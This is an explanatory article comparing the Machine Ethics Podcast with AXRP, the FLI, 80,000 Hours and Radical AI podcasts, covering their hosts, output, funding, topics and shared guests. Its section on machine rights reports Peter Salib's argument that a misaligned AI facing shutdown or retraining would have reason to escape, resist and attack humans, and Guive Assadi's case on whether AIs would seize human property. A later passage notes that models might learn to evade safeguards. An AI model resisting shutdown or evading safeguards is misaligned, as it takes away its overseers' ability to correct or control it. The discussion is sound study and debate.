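# The Machine Ethics Podcast Compared with Other AI Ethics and Safety Podcasts

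## Who makes these podcasts, and how long has each lasted?

The Machine Ethics Podcast is an interview series about the ethics of artificial intelligence. Ben Byford, a web and games developer in Bristol, England, released the first episode in March 2016 and still hosts the show. Four other podcasts cover related topics. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, makes one of them. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours makes the 80,000 Hours Podcast. The researcher Daniel Filan makes AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast. Two doctoral students in Colorado started the Radical AI Podcast in 2020, and it ended in 2023.

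Five terms come up often on these shows and are easy to confuse. **AI ethics** is the study of how AI systems affect people now and how people ought to build and use them. It covers bias, privacy, work and accountability. **Machine ethics** is the narrower study of whether, and how, anyone can build a machine that acts on moral principles. If a patient refuses medicine from a hospital robot, how the robot should decide what to do is a question for machine ethics, while AI ethics covers whether the hospital should have bought the robot and who is responsible for its mistakes.

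**AI safety** is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. These shows mostly discuss harm from very capable future systems. **AI alignment** is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This is hard partly because designers can only plan for situations they have thought of. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, describes a robot whose designer planned only for grass, gravel and gold. If the robot meets a fourth kind of terrain, it can no longer rely on its instructions to reflect what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model that lets the robot detect when its instructions may be unreliable.

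**Existential risk**, the "x-risk" in AXRP's name, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Filan says on AXRP's website that the purpose of the research he discusses is to reduce that risk from AI.

### The people behind the shows

Byford worked mainly as a freelance web designer from 2009 to 2018, according to the notes to sour.studio's *Machine Learning Ethics* (2025), an episode of another podcast on which he was the guest. His clients included Virgin.com, the BFI and small businesses, and he often acted as go-between for developers and the people paying them. Since then he has mainly worked on computer games and talked and written about AI ethics. He has also run a co-working space for game developers.

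Byford started ethicalby.design, a consultancy for companies that want to put responsible AI into practice, after the Machine Ethics Podcast began. He told listeners about it in his notes to episode 21, in July 2018. The podcast's homepage now credits the show to both Byford and ethicalby.design.

Byford writes on the Machine Ethics Podcast "About" page that he began the show to extend his own growing interest in AI and its ethics. He hopes it will promote debate about technology and society, and encourage people to make technology, especially decision-making algorithms, that promotes "human ideals". He intends it for both the general public and practitioners. Most episodes are a conversation with one guest. Byford likes to ask early on what AI is, and he has compiled the answers into three episodes. He also publishes end-of-year reviews, conference recordings and an occasional "DeepDive"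 with several experts. Episode 46, an ordinary interview, runs for 54 minutes.

AXRP has a narrower focus. Filan launched it in December 2020 as a doctoral candidate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and his first three guests were also CHAI researchers (CHAI, *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast*, 2021). He does the interviews himself, typically discussing a paper or a line of work with a researcher, and publishes a transcript. The five episodes from August 2025 to August 2026 last between 1 hour 47 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes. Three successive editors and a transcription assistant have also worked on the show.

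The Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast belongs to the organisation, and its hosts have changed over time. Lucas Perry, who worked at FLI on risks from AI and nuclear weapons, started a series called the AI Alignment Podcast on 4 April 2018. He opened it by welcoming listeners "back" to the Future of Life Institute Podcast, so the series was part of an existing show. Gus Docker, who studied philosophy and computer science in Copenhagen, now hosts and directs the main show. FLI says the podcast covers the risks and opportunities of powerful technologies, including biotechnology and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

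The 80,000 Hours Podcast began in 2017. Its parent organisation advises people on careers that do the most good. Rob Wiblin, the show's first host, established its format of long interviews about pressing world problems, and a growing share of the show has been about AI.

The Radical AI Podcast grew out of a complaint over a beer and was hosted by Dylan Doyle-Burke, a former minister studying religion at the University of Denver, and Jessie Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder who worked on fairness in recommender systems. They had met at a conference in Barcelona. In *46. Belief Systems and AI with Dylan Doyle-Burke* (Byford and Doyle-Burke, 2020), Doyle-Burke says he had tried to teach himself AI ethics from podcasts, including Byford's, and had found many of them hard to follow. He was also tired of conferences where everyone on stage was a straight white man.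 He and Smith set out to put historically marginalised people at the centre of their show. Episodes came out weekly at first and usually lasted about an hour. The hosts spent the last five to fifteen minutes discussing what they had heard.

The Radical AI Podcast's hosts have given three different launch dates. Doyle-Burke told Byford it was 10 April 2020. *Why We Do This* (2020), which marked six months of the show, gives 9 April, and *2020 Hindsight*, their new year episode, gives March. March is probably when they started work, since they had planned to interview people in person and the first lockdown arrived the week before they were due to begin. The best date for the first release is 9 April.

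### Span and output

Episode 1 of the Machine Ethics Podcast appeared on 8 March 2016 and episode 119 on 1 December 2026, almost ten years and nine months later. Its run is longer than those of AXRP, Radical AI and the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Only the FLI Podcast might be older.

The average is about 11 episodes a year, though the yearly totals flatter some years. Eight of the 119 are compilations of clips from earlier interviews, and one, episode 61, is a short introduction to the show. Taking those nine out leaves 110 episodes with new conversations or recordings:

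| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 8 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| With new material | 8 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 13 |

The first count peaks in 2021. On the second count, 2021 is an ordinary year and the busiest years are 2020 and 2026, so the show is making as much new material in its eleventh calendar year as it ever has. Output fell in 2022 on both counts, and that year includes the show's longest gap between episodes, from 25 February to 12 July.

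AXRP, by contrast, has more episodes than its latest number indicates. Filan released number 50, an interview with the forecaster Eli Lifland, on 2 August 2026. But he has also used decimals, including a 7.5 and nine episodes numbered 38.0 to 38.8 in place of a single 38. With number 50 added, Filan's own list has 59 interviews and four announcements, which matches the 63 items in the feed on 7 September 2026.

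Doyle-Burke and Smith released 51 episodes of Radical AI in their first nine months, more than half of the show's total. About 25 followed in 2021, nine in 2022 and five in 2023, the last of them a farewell on 9 August. The total is 91 in radio.at's *The Radical AI Podcast*, a directory listing, while the numbering in Metacast's *The Radical AI Podcast* stops at 90.

| | Machine Ethics Podcast | AXRP | Radical AI |
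|---|---|---|---|
| First episode | 8 March 2016 | December 2020 | 9 April 2020 |
| Latest episode counted | 1 December 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 9 August 2023 (final) |
| Span | 10 years 9 months | 5 years 8 months | 3 years 4 months |
| Episodes | 119 (110 with new material) | 59 interviews | 91 |
| Average per year | 11 (10 with new material) | 10 | 27 |

Byford and Filan have thus released episodes at almost the same average pace, though Filan has slowed down. From 7 August 2025 through 2 August 2026, he released five interviews, with one gap of nearly five months and another of more than five. Byford released 11 new episodes in the same period. The two may still have released about the same number of hours. Filan's five episodes total just over 11 hours, and Byford's 11 would total about 10 if they all ran as long as episode 46. That estimate rests on one episode, but it shows why counting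 episodes alone understates AXRP's output.

### What keeps a show going

Byford asks listeners to support him through Patreon, a service for regular donations, and directs anyone who wants consultancy to ethicalby.design. He gives no figures for either on the site. He had been podcasting for more than two years and had released 20 episodes before he announced the consultancy, so consulting cannot have funded the show's start. It may have subsidised the show since, but it is just as possible that the show pays for itself by bringing in consulting clients.

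Filan has received grants, including an early one from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects and has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report lists $5,280 for Filan to cover audio editing, transcription and recording space. The grant was about 0.3% of the $1.65 million the fund gave out in that round, and it did not cover Filan's own time.

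Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, said she backed him because she thought he asked good questions. She also thought that researchers talking informally often reveal why they did the work and how far they trust its conclusions, which is often hard to tell from published papers. Download numbers and a few personal anecdotes from listeners finally convinced her. AXRP was about four months old when the fund paid out, and already part of a small professional world. Adam Gleave, one of two fund managers who stood aside from the decision, had been the guest on its first episode.

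Filan also names Lightspeed Grants as a past supporter, and he takes donations from listeners. In AXRP's *Some announcements* (2023), he offered a look at his episode notes for $20 a month and, for $50 a month, a "currently very high" chance of hearing him thank the listener by name. A shop selling T-shirts, stickers and jigsaw puzzles was about to close. On his page about supporting the show, Filan says donations also show him and his funders that people value the podcast. A modest Patreon income can therefore help to win a larger grant.

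At FLI and 80,000 Hours, making the podcast is part of somebody's job. Perry hosted while working on FLI's other projects, and Docker's job title includes the podcast. An organisation can replace a host who leaves, but replacing Byford or Filan would turn their shows into something else. Still, paying staff does more to keep a feed going than to preserve any one programme within it. For example, FLI still makes the FLI Podcast but no longer runs the AI Alignment Podcast as a separate series.

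Doyle-Burke and Smith had no such support at first. Six months in, they told listeners that they had made "zero money" and had spent some of their savings. One of them, half joking, put the work at forty hours a week, on top of their doctoral studies. They wanted to turn the project into a nonprofit so that they could apply for grants and pay themselves something. (Doyle-Burke had already described it to Byford as a nonprofit that August, but in October they were still trying to incorporate.)

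The IEEE Standards Association, the standards-setting arm of a professional body for engineers, agreed to sponsor ten episodes of The Radical AI Podcast on how people measure the success of AI systems, as the hosts announced in *Measurementality*. Only seven appeared in the feed, the last on 19 December 2021. The show then published nothing for four months, resumed on a roughly monthly schedule in April 2022, and ended sixteen months later.

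It is unclear why The Radical AI Podcast ended. The farewell lasts a little over 20 minutes, and in its description on the podcast's feed the hosts write only that the show has "unfortunately reached its end" and thank their listeners. Lack of money is the obvious guess, but the evidence is mixed. The hosts had complained of it, and the two organisations with paid staff still have podcasts. However, Byford has kept going for a decade on donations and income from his other work, and Radical AI's output was already falling in 2021, when it had a sponsor.

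Doctoral students may also run out of time, although Filan was a doctoral student too when he started AXRP, which is still running. Within months he had a grant to pay for editing and transcription, which may be the help that Doyle-Burke and Smith lacked. Two shows are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Pace seems at least as plausible an explanation as money for how long these podcasts last. Byford made eight episodes in his first year, while Doyle-Burke and Smith made more than six times as many in nine months. A host who has never promised a weekly show can also stop for a while with little harm to the podcast, as Byford did in 2022 and Filan did in 2026. But Radical AI still closed, more than a year after moving to a monthly schedule.

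## Do the shows cover AI ethics, AI safety or both?

The Machine Ethics Podcast and Radical AI are ethics shows, and AXRP is a safety show. The FLI Podcast is mainly about safety but covers a fair amount of ethics. The 80,000 Hours Podcast used to cover many subjects but is now mostly about AI.

The makers' own descriptions largely match this. Byford's homepage for the Machine Ethics Podcast describes it as "Conversations on AI Ethics". The AXRP interviews that Filan lists stick to his aim of reducing existential risk. Their titles mention subjects such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network), AI-enabled coups and suing AI labs, but not privacy, discrimination or jobs.

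The Future of Life Institute aims to reduce "global catastrophic and existential risk", but it categorizes its podcast episodes rather loosely. Its "Existential Risk" category includes a 2021 interview with the astronomer Avi Loeb about aliens and space archaeology.

On The Radical AI Podcast's website, Doyle-Burke and Smith answer the question of what "radical" means with "We're on a mission to find out." They then list the people they have in mind, including the "under-represented" and "unheard", along with ideas such as justice and liberation.

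They are also interested in power. Nikhil Dharmaraj, an intern on the show in 2021, wanted to know how to return technological power to the people surveillance marginalises most. Another intern, Lena Wang, was concerned with racial bias in prison and policing technology and with the military uses of computer vision. On this view, even a face recognition system that makes no mistakes with any group can be unjust, because of who controls it and whom they use it on. Byford covers discrimination too, but he also interviews people who build and sell AI.

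### Counting the Machine Ethics Podcast's episodes

Only three of the Machine Ethics Podcast's 119 episodes (2.5%) are mainly about alignment or existential risk. Episode 40 features the researcher Rohin Shah on alignment, and episode 51 features the science communicator Robert Miles on the safety of human-level AI. In episode 109, *Intelligence explosion with James Barrat*, Byford and Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*, discuss AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

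This count uses the titles and descriptions that Byford publishes. Each episode counts toward the subject named in its title or, if the title is vague, the subject that comes first or takes up the most space in its description.

| Main subject | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment or existential risk | 3 | 2.5% |
| Whether machines can act morally, or deserve moral treatment | 13 | 10.9% |
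| Other single subjects, such as law, business, privacy, design, work and art | 82 | 68.9% |
| Mixed: conferences, panels and reviews of the year | 12 | 10.1% |
| Compilations and the introduction | 9 | 7.6% |

Despite the show's name, only a minority of its episodes are also about machine ethics in the strict sense. The 82 episodes on other subjects range from insurance for driverless cars to comedy.

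Four more episodes could arguably be counted with the three on alignment or existential risk. In episode 2, Calum Chace discusses "friendly" AI, as well as the end of Moore's law and his own books. Dan Faggella talks about a post-human future in episode 27, and the review of 2023 (episode 84) covers existential risk and that year's AI Safety Summit. Oliver Bridge discusses superintelligence and alignment in episode 104, though the main subject is how to foster morality in people and machines. Counting all four would raise the share of episodes on alignment or existential risk to 5.9%.

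Byford's own labels are broader. In the Machine Ethics Podcast's *Playlists*, which run to episode 106, "Existential risk" has six episodes, including one about art. Byford put Miles under "AGI" instead (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He also files episode 111, *Effects of AI with Dietmar Fischer*, under existential risk, although extinction is one of its many topics. Together, the two playlists, episode 111 and the seven episodes above include 13 different episodes, or 11%.

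The count misses passing mentions. Byford ends his Machine Ethics Podcast interviews by asking what excites and scares the guest about the future, so existential risk can come up on any episode. But it doesn't seem to dominate the answers. His description of episode 59, the first compilation of guests' fears, mentions surveillance, deepfakes, climate change and capitalism, but not human extinction.

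Episode 118, "AI Delusion", covers the safety movement itself. The guest, David Gerard, produces the newsletter *Pivot to AI*. An episode of another podcast, Stilgherrian's *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard*, describes him as "suitably cynical" about the AI bubble. Byford's description of episode 118 lists topics including "the cult of AI and effective altruism" and "AI doomers", a dismissive name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. The wording is unfriendly, but the description doesn't include Gerard's arguments. Most of the other topics are economic, such as bubbles, pricing and who is making money.

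### Rights for machines

David Gunkel on the Machine Ethics Podcast, and Peter Salib and Guive Assadi on AXRP, all defend rights for machines mainly because they think those rights would benefit humans, though they disagree about what humans need protection from.

Gunkel, a philosopher and media scholar at Northern Illinois University, compares robots to rivers in Byford and Gunkel's *Robot Rights with David Gunkel* (2020). A river feels nothing when somebody dams it, but the dam can harm the people and animals that depend on it. The law has only two categories, persons and property, so an indigenous group in New Zealand asked for a river to count as a legal person. Gunkel thinks even today's unfeeling robots might need rights for a similar reason, "because of what it might do to us" if they had none.

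Gunkel uses the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's division of rights into claims, powers, privileges and immunities. Under this scheme, a robot could have one narrow claim, such as a claim against vandals, without having the right to vote, so robot rights would not be human rights.

Gunkel also thinks people decide whether something is a "who" or a "what" by living with it. His grandfather shot dogs that wouldn't hunt, because he saw them as broken tools. Gunkel's vet now calls him a "pet parent". People's relationships with dogs changed although the dogs did not, and Gunkel expects that relationships with robots may shift in the same way, whatever the designers intend.

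Byford objected that two people might treat the same robot differently and reach opposite moral conclusions. Gunkel agreed that this could be a problem, but said it would also give them something to discuss. A bigger problem is the lack of evidence that mistreating robots makes people treat each other worse. Byford mentioned children who pick up bad habits from talking to Siri and Alexa, but only as an anecdote.

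Similarly, the political scientist Josh Gellers assesses the status of robots in *Rights for Robots* by drawing on animal rights and the rights of nature. Byford and Gellers discuss those subjects in *The moral status of non-humans with Josh Gellers* (2023), along with the dispute over LaMDA, a Google language model that one of the company's engineers believed was sentient.

On AXRP, the danger is that AI systems will attack humans. In Filan's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, sets out the argument of his paper with Goldstein, *AI Rights for Human Safety*. If a capable AI system has goals that differ somewhat from its owner's, the owner has commercial reasons to switch it off or retrain it, and may legally do so. The system then has a reason to escape or resist. Because it can expect humans to try to shut it down if they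 catch it, it also has a reason to attack them as hard as it can. Humans can foresee this and have the same reason to attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would do better if they left each other alone, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

A peace treaty would not solve this, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. Humans could then trade computing time to a system for, say, a cure for one kind of cancer, and a court could enforce the deal. Both sides gain from each deal and can expect more, whereas they can fight an all-out war only once. If the trade can go on indefinitely, its value eventually exceeds anything either side could win by fighting.

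Filan pointed out that a side that knows it will win faces no dilemma. Salib agreed that the basic model does not cover systems too weak to pose a threat or too strong to face one. He added that a strong system might still hold back if it valued trade with humans enough, which leaves open what happens once humans have little to sell.

Assadi tries to answer that in Filan's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He is the chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. He imagines that AI systems do all the work and humans live off their property. He thinks the systems would still leave that property alone, for the same reason that the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's roughly trillion dollars of property and share it out. A seizure would make everybody else wonder whose property would be taken next.

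Filan replied that the AI systems could adopt a rule that allows robbing only those who do no useful work. Assadi said that each system will probably become obsolete one day too, and will not want a rule that lets others rob it then. This argument depends on the systems expecting to become obsolete, and Filan thought it plausible that they would be much easier to upgrade than humans.

Assadi's historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. He cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories and industrial output fell by 80%. But the people they robbed were running much of the economy, and humans in Assadi's scenario would not be.

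The arguments on the two shows also apply to different machines. Gunkel's applies even to a simple robot with no goals, as long as people respond to it socially. Salib's and Assadi's apply only to systems with lasting goals, and Assadi would not yet give property to Claude 4.5 Opus, a leading model from late 2025. A program that runs unseen in a data centre might have a strong case under Salib's argument but almost none under Gunkel's.

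### Companion chatbots

Byford and FLI have made very similar episodes about companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. Byford's guest in *Companion AI with Giulia Trojano* (Byford and Trojano, 2025) is a competition lawyer who brings cases against technology companies. Her main example is Replika, an app whose makers marketed it as a soulmate who would always be there, although they could change it whenever they liked. After Italy's data protection regulator investigated, they removed erotic role play, a feature they had pushed users to pay for, and some users said their companions had been "lobotomized".

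Trojano thinks the underlying problem is commercial. Companies profit when people keep talking, so they have a reason to build emotional attachment whether or not it helps the user. She also worries that companions are a cheap substitute for youth clubs and other free places to meet, and that people who talk mostly to agreeable chatbots get less practice handling disagreement. Parental controls can mean more surveillance of private conversations, so they are not an easy fix.

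However, she would not ban companions. Some people who are housebound or isolated find them comforting, and nobody has done long-term studies of whether they help or harm such users overall. One of her proposals, partly a provocation, is to make companies let users download and keep their companions.

The Future of Life Institute released *How AI Companions Trap Users Through Addictive Design (with Claire Boine)* on 12 June 2026. Boine teaches technology law and AI governance at the European University Institute. Her conversation with Docker covered design that fosters dependency, apps that start free and then charge, the exposure of intimate data, risks to children and gaps in the law. Nearly all of these topics would have suited Byford's show, and the published summary does not mention extinction.

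The clearest difference is a 13-minute chapter called "Rethinking alignment framing", on a show where alignment is a familiar subject. According to the summary, AI policy should distinguish technical alignment from incentives and social harms. A companion app, for example, can do exactly what its maker wants by keeping people attached and paying, and still be bad for them. Trojano makes much the same point when she says a companion is "never really aligned" with its user.

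Besides the Boine interview, the Future of Life Institute released *Why AI Chatbots Are a Rival to the Family (with Michael Toscano)* in 2026 and followed it in October with an interview with Sherry Turkle on machines that encourage people to become attached to them.

### Where the labels fail

A podcast about AI alignment can spend an hour on moral philosophy. On the AI Alignment Podcast in 2018, Lucas Perry interviewed Brian Tomasik and David Pearce about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are objectively true. He also interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill about moral uncertainty, or how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. These are alignment questions because somebody has to decide which goals an AI system should pursue, and people's goals conflict.

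They are also machine ethics questions. That same year, Byford spoke to the philosopher Derek Leben about how to design a moral algorithm. Leben starts from John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules for society without knowing what place they will have in it. From this he defends a "maximin" rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Although Leben defended one moral theory while MacAskill asked what to do without a settled one, either conversation could have appeared on the other show.

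The Future of Life Institute's interview *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI* (2024) devotes almost ten minutes to AI ethics and AI safety as fields, and its summary mentions "the illusory divide between AI ethics and AI safety". Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode Justice (now Encode) at 15, has worked in both fields.

She described that change to 80,000 Hours in 2026. In 2020 she worried about biased or unreliable AI in areas such as criminal justice, and thought the main danger was that people would overestimate it. Using ChatGPT in her first year at college changed her mind. Now she worries more that society underestimates AI, and she works on existential-scale risks.

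So the divide is partly real. Revanur's two worries rest on opposite mistakes about how capable AI is. But both are about people handing over authority to machines, and the same political campaigns can address both. Encode has helped bring together safety advocates, musicians who want to protect their voices from cloning, and mothers whose children died after using AI companions. So far, their coalition has helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. Revanur says it is much easier to unite such groups against something than for something.

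### The 80,000 Hours Podcast's turn to AI

In an older description of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Wiblin and Rodriguez promised in-depth conversations about "the world's most pressing problems". In a newer one, 80,000 Hours promises "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence". The change followed a 2025 decision by 80,000 Hours, which thought it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030, to focus the whole organisation on helping that go well.

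The 80,000 Hours podcast team explained its plans that November in *Changes to the 80k podcast*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. The team expected around 80% of episodes to be about AI "for the foreseeable future". It also wanted to reach people who would soon have to make decisions about AI without a background in it.

Several listeners replied that the show had already become narrow and repetitive. One had recommended it to dozens of people over the years but to nobody since the switch. Another said that friends who would once have listened to three hours on vaccines, and perhaps come to AI later, now had nothing to draw them to the show. These were forum regulars who chose to comment, so we can't infer from their replies what most listeners thought. But some already cared about AI, and one worked in AI and was interested in safety, so they were not just objecting to the subject.

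One listener also complained that discussion of AI risk came mostly from white men in rich Western countries, and asked to hear from people from other regions, faiths and walks of life. Doyle-Burke and Smith had started Radical AI because of a similar complaint about AI ethics.

A member of the team admitted to having had the same worry about narrowness, but said a more interesting show was not necessarily more useful, since a dull podcast can still influence policy and an interview that bores regular subscribers might persuade strangers who find it on YouTube. They still accepted that the show had "swung too far" and promised more unexpected guests and a wider range of topics, although the shift itself would stay. According to another reply, there would probably still be occasional episodes like those on evaluating development programmes and shaping markets, "but fewer".

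## Which guests have appeared on more than one show?

Rohin Shah, who now leads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind, is the only guest to have appeared on both the Machine Ethics Podcast and AXRP. AXRP shares many more guests with the other podcasts about AI safety, and the Machine Ethics Podcast shares a few with Radical AI.

| Shows | Shared guests | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Ethics and AXRP | 1 | Rohin Shah |
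| Machine Ethics and FLI | at least 2 | Dan Faggella, Shah |
| Machine Ethics and 80,000 Hours | at least 1 | Shah |
| Machine Ethics and Radical AI | at least 4 | Eleanor Drage, John C. Havens, Kerry McInerney, Steven Umbrello |
| AXRP and FLI | at least 7 | Anthony Aguirre, Ajeya Cotra, David Duvenaud, Adam Gleave, Ryan Greenblatt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Shah |
| AXRP and 80,000 Hours | at least 9 | Beth Barnes, Cotra, Duvenaud, Greenblatt, Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike, Neel Nanda, Shah, Buck Shlegeris |
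| FLI and 80,000 Hours | at least 12 | Cotra, Duvenaud, Greenblatt, Annie Jacobsen, Daniel Kokotajlo, Nathan Labenz, William MacAskill, Zvi Mowshowitz, Sneha Revanur, Anders Sandberg, Jeff Sebo, Shah |
| Radical AI and AXRP, FLI or 80,000 Hours | none found | |

Only the lists for the Machine Ethics Podcast and AXRP are complete, so most of these figures are minimums. The main list for 80,000 Hours starts in mid-2023 and skips episodes 193 and 215. The FLI names come from scattered episode pages and directories. The Radical AI count covers the titles of 50 of the 91 episodes, plus three guests Doyle-Burke named when he spoke to Byford.

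The count is based on names in episode titles and descriptions, so it misses anyone who spoke at a conference or on a panel without a credit. It counts people rather than appearances and leaves out clips reused in Byford's compilations. It includes Drage's fellow guest, whom Radical AI lists as Kerry Mackereth and Byford lists as Kerry McInerney. Adding Paul Christiano, whose Hinton Lectures 80,000 Hours released in 2026, would bring that show's overlap with AXRP to ten.

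Longer-running shows have more chances to share guests. If two shows picked guests at random from the same pool, tripling one show's guest list would triple the expected overlap. The 80,000 Hours Podcast had 338 episodes by June 2026, nearly three times as many as the Machine Ethics Podcast, though some are article readings and compilations. But it shares at least nine times as many guests with AXRP as the Machine Ethics Podcast does, so size can't fully explain the difference.

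Up to episode 49, Filan interviewed 56 people on AXRP, and at least 12 of them, about one in five, have also been on the FLI Podcast or the 80,000 Hours Podcast. The overlap between the Machine Ethics Podcast and Radical AI is harder to interpret because two of the four shared guests, Drage and McInerney, appeared together on both shows, so the overlap amounts to three bookings.

### Rohin Shah's interviews

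Shah is a useful test case because Lucas Perry and Filan both asked him about the same research on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system watches what people do and works out what they want. This is difficult because people make mistakes. Shah's example is a graduate student who procrastinates and misses a paper deadline. A system that assumes the student planned perfectly might conclude that graduate students like missing deadlines. Shah and three colleagues tried to get a neural network to learn people's biases and their goals at the same time.

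In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), Perry asked Shah to explain this work and how it fitted into alignment. He also asked about an impossibility result Shah mentioned. Shah explained that nobody can tell what he wants from his behaviour alone. If he picks an apple over an orange, he may like apples and be good at getting what he wants, or he may like oranges and always choose the opposite of what he wants.

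Perry then moved on to personal identity, population ethics and whether the history of life on Earth might have a single goal. Shah said he wasn't sure what Perry was proposing, but the questions led him to explain his main doubt about the method, which is that people's current values may not suit a very different future. For example, if people could copy themselves as software, someone could make millions of copies and decide every election under one vote per person. Shah therefore preferred AI systems that do what people want now and change as people change.

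Two years later, in AXRP's second episode, Filan (2020) focused on how the method worked. He raised the apples-and-oranges problem, asking whether the project was "literally impossible". Shah agreed that it was impossible without extra assumptions. A network trained only to match human behaviour learned more or less arbitrary goals, and pursuing them earned about zero reward on average.

Shah's paper tries two ways around this. In the first, the researchers give the network the true goals for half of the tasks. It learns the person's biases from those tasks, then uses what it has learned to infer the goals in the rest. In the second, they assume that people are nearly right. They train the network to plan perfectly, then let it make changes to fit the behaviour it sees, in the hope that the changes will capture the biases. (The "human" behaviour in these experiments was simulated.)

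Filan asked why they had only started the network from a perfect planner and had not also penalised it for moving too far away. Shah said that starting there was the first approach that had occurred to him, and that Filan's idea seemed better. Asya Bergal valued this kind of frankness when she backed AXRP's grant.

Filan also asked Shah to explain some terms for listeners, including "bias" and the type of neural network he had used. Filan left other terms undefined, and a listener who had never studied machine learning would probably have struggled with his questions about Boltzmann distributions and regularisation. Perry also expected listeners to have some background, but more of it was philosophical.

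Between those two interviews, Shah appeared on the Machine Ethics Podcast. The host was Ben Gilburt, who writes and talks about the future of technology, so Byford has not interviewed anyone on AXRP's list. The description of *AI alignment with Rohin Shah* (Gilburt and Shah, 2020) lists alignment and ways to constrain AI. It also lists recommendation algorithms and extremism, appropriate uses of AI and "the fuzziness of fairness", which are much closer to the podcast's usual subjects. The episode lasts just under 38 minutes. Most of its topics need little technical knowledge to introduce, but the description doesn't show how deeply the two men discussed them.

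The three interviews came out within two years, and Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI throughout. The differences between the interviews are therefore probably due more to the hosts than to any change in Shah.

Even so, interviews on a single show can assume different levels of knowledge. Perry brought Shah back in April 2019 for a two-part survey of technical alignment research, and the second part, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* (2019), runs for 67 minutes. The Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021) starts with a more basic question, "What is AI alignment?", and turns to human extinction about 16 minutes in.

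These are harder to compare with Shah's interviews on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, because both his job and AI had changed by then. He first appeared there in 2023, in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, after joining DeepMind's technical safety team. The second interview came out on 2 June 2026 and lasts 2 hours 48 minutes, more than four times as long as Gilburt's.

By then Shah was running a team, so Wiblin could ask what it was like to make safety changes at a large AI company and which jobs were hard to fill. Shah said that Gemini, Google's main AI model, has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speaking several languages to responding quickly. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make something else worse. His team therefore increasingly needs people who can implement obvious safety measures, as well as researchers with new ideas.

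Wiblin also asked why Shah was unenthusiastic about companies making firm safety commitments. Shah replied that good ideas go out of date. Two or three years earlier, researchers had liked the idea of training models on more writing about alignment so that the models could help with alignment research. Now many would rather remove that writing from the training data, partly because a misaligned model could learn from it how to evade safeguards. A company that had promised to follow the earlier advice would still be bound by it.

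Listeners need little mathematics to follow the interview, but they do need some idea of how AI companies work and why safety researchers distrust them. Wiblin recorded it on 4 December 2025, six months before its release, a long delay given how fast AI was changing.

The safety shows share many guests partly because researchers in a small field use each other's work, and podcast hosts who follow the field end up inviting the same people. For example, when Shah was asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, he chose Redwood Research's work on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had discussed that work on AXRP, and both had also been on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. After Shah's answer, Wiblin encouraged listeners to go back to his episode with Shlegeris.

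### Dan Faggella and the ethics guests

Dan Faggella is the other guest known to have been on both the Machine Ethics Podcast and the FLI Podcast. When he spoke to Byford in January 2019, he was at Emerj, a company that advises businesses on AI. They discussed the "post-human trajectory", AI ethicists, and his conversations with governments and companies. On the FLI Podcast, he talked about whether humanity should eventually create AGI, how AI will shift power between institutions, and which industries are using it well. Both interviews seem to have covered the distant future as well as present-day business, whereas Shah's topics varied much more from show to show.

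The guests Byford shares with Radical AI are more typical of his show. Steven Umbrello works on value sensitive design, an approach to designing technology that accounts for human values at every stage. He discussed it on both shows in 2021, focusing on everyday software development with Byford and on killer robots with Doyle-Burke and Smith.

John C. Havens appeared on the Machine Ethics Podcast in 2019 and on Radical AI the following year. He told Byford about his work on ethical design standards at the IEEE and argued that GDP is a poor measure of the future people should want. The IEEE's standards arm later sponsored Radical AI's series on how to measure success in AI. Havens may have been involved in the sponsorship, but his appearances on both shows aren't enough to establish that.

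### Interviews with other podcasters

Byford often invites other podcasters onto his show. As early as November 2017, he and Josh Artus, who made a podcast for Conscious Cities, interviewed each other about AI and the built environment.

In autumn 2020, Byford interviewed Doyle-Burke and Smith in separate episodes because he was interested in how people from such different backgrounds had come to work together. In the first, he and Doyle-Burke discussed Radical AI's purpose. Doyle-Burke said the name came from Smith, who had wished they could do "something more radical". The two Radical AI hosts knew the word had a history in the United States, especially in the Black radical tradition, and were careful not to claim that history as their own.

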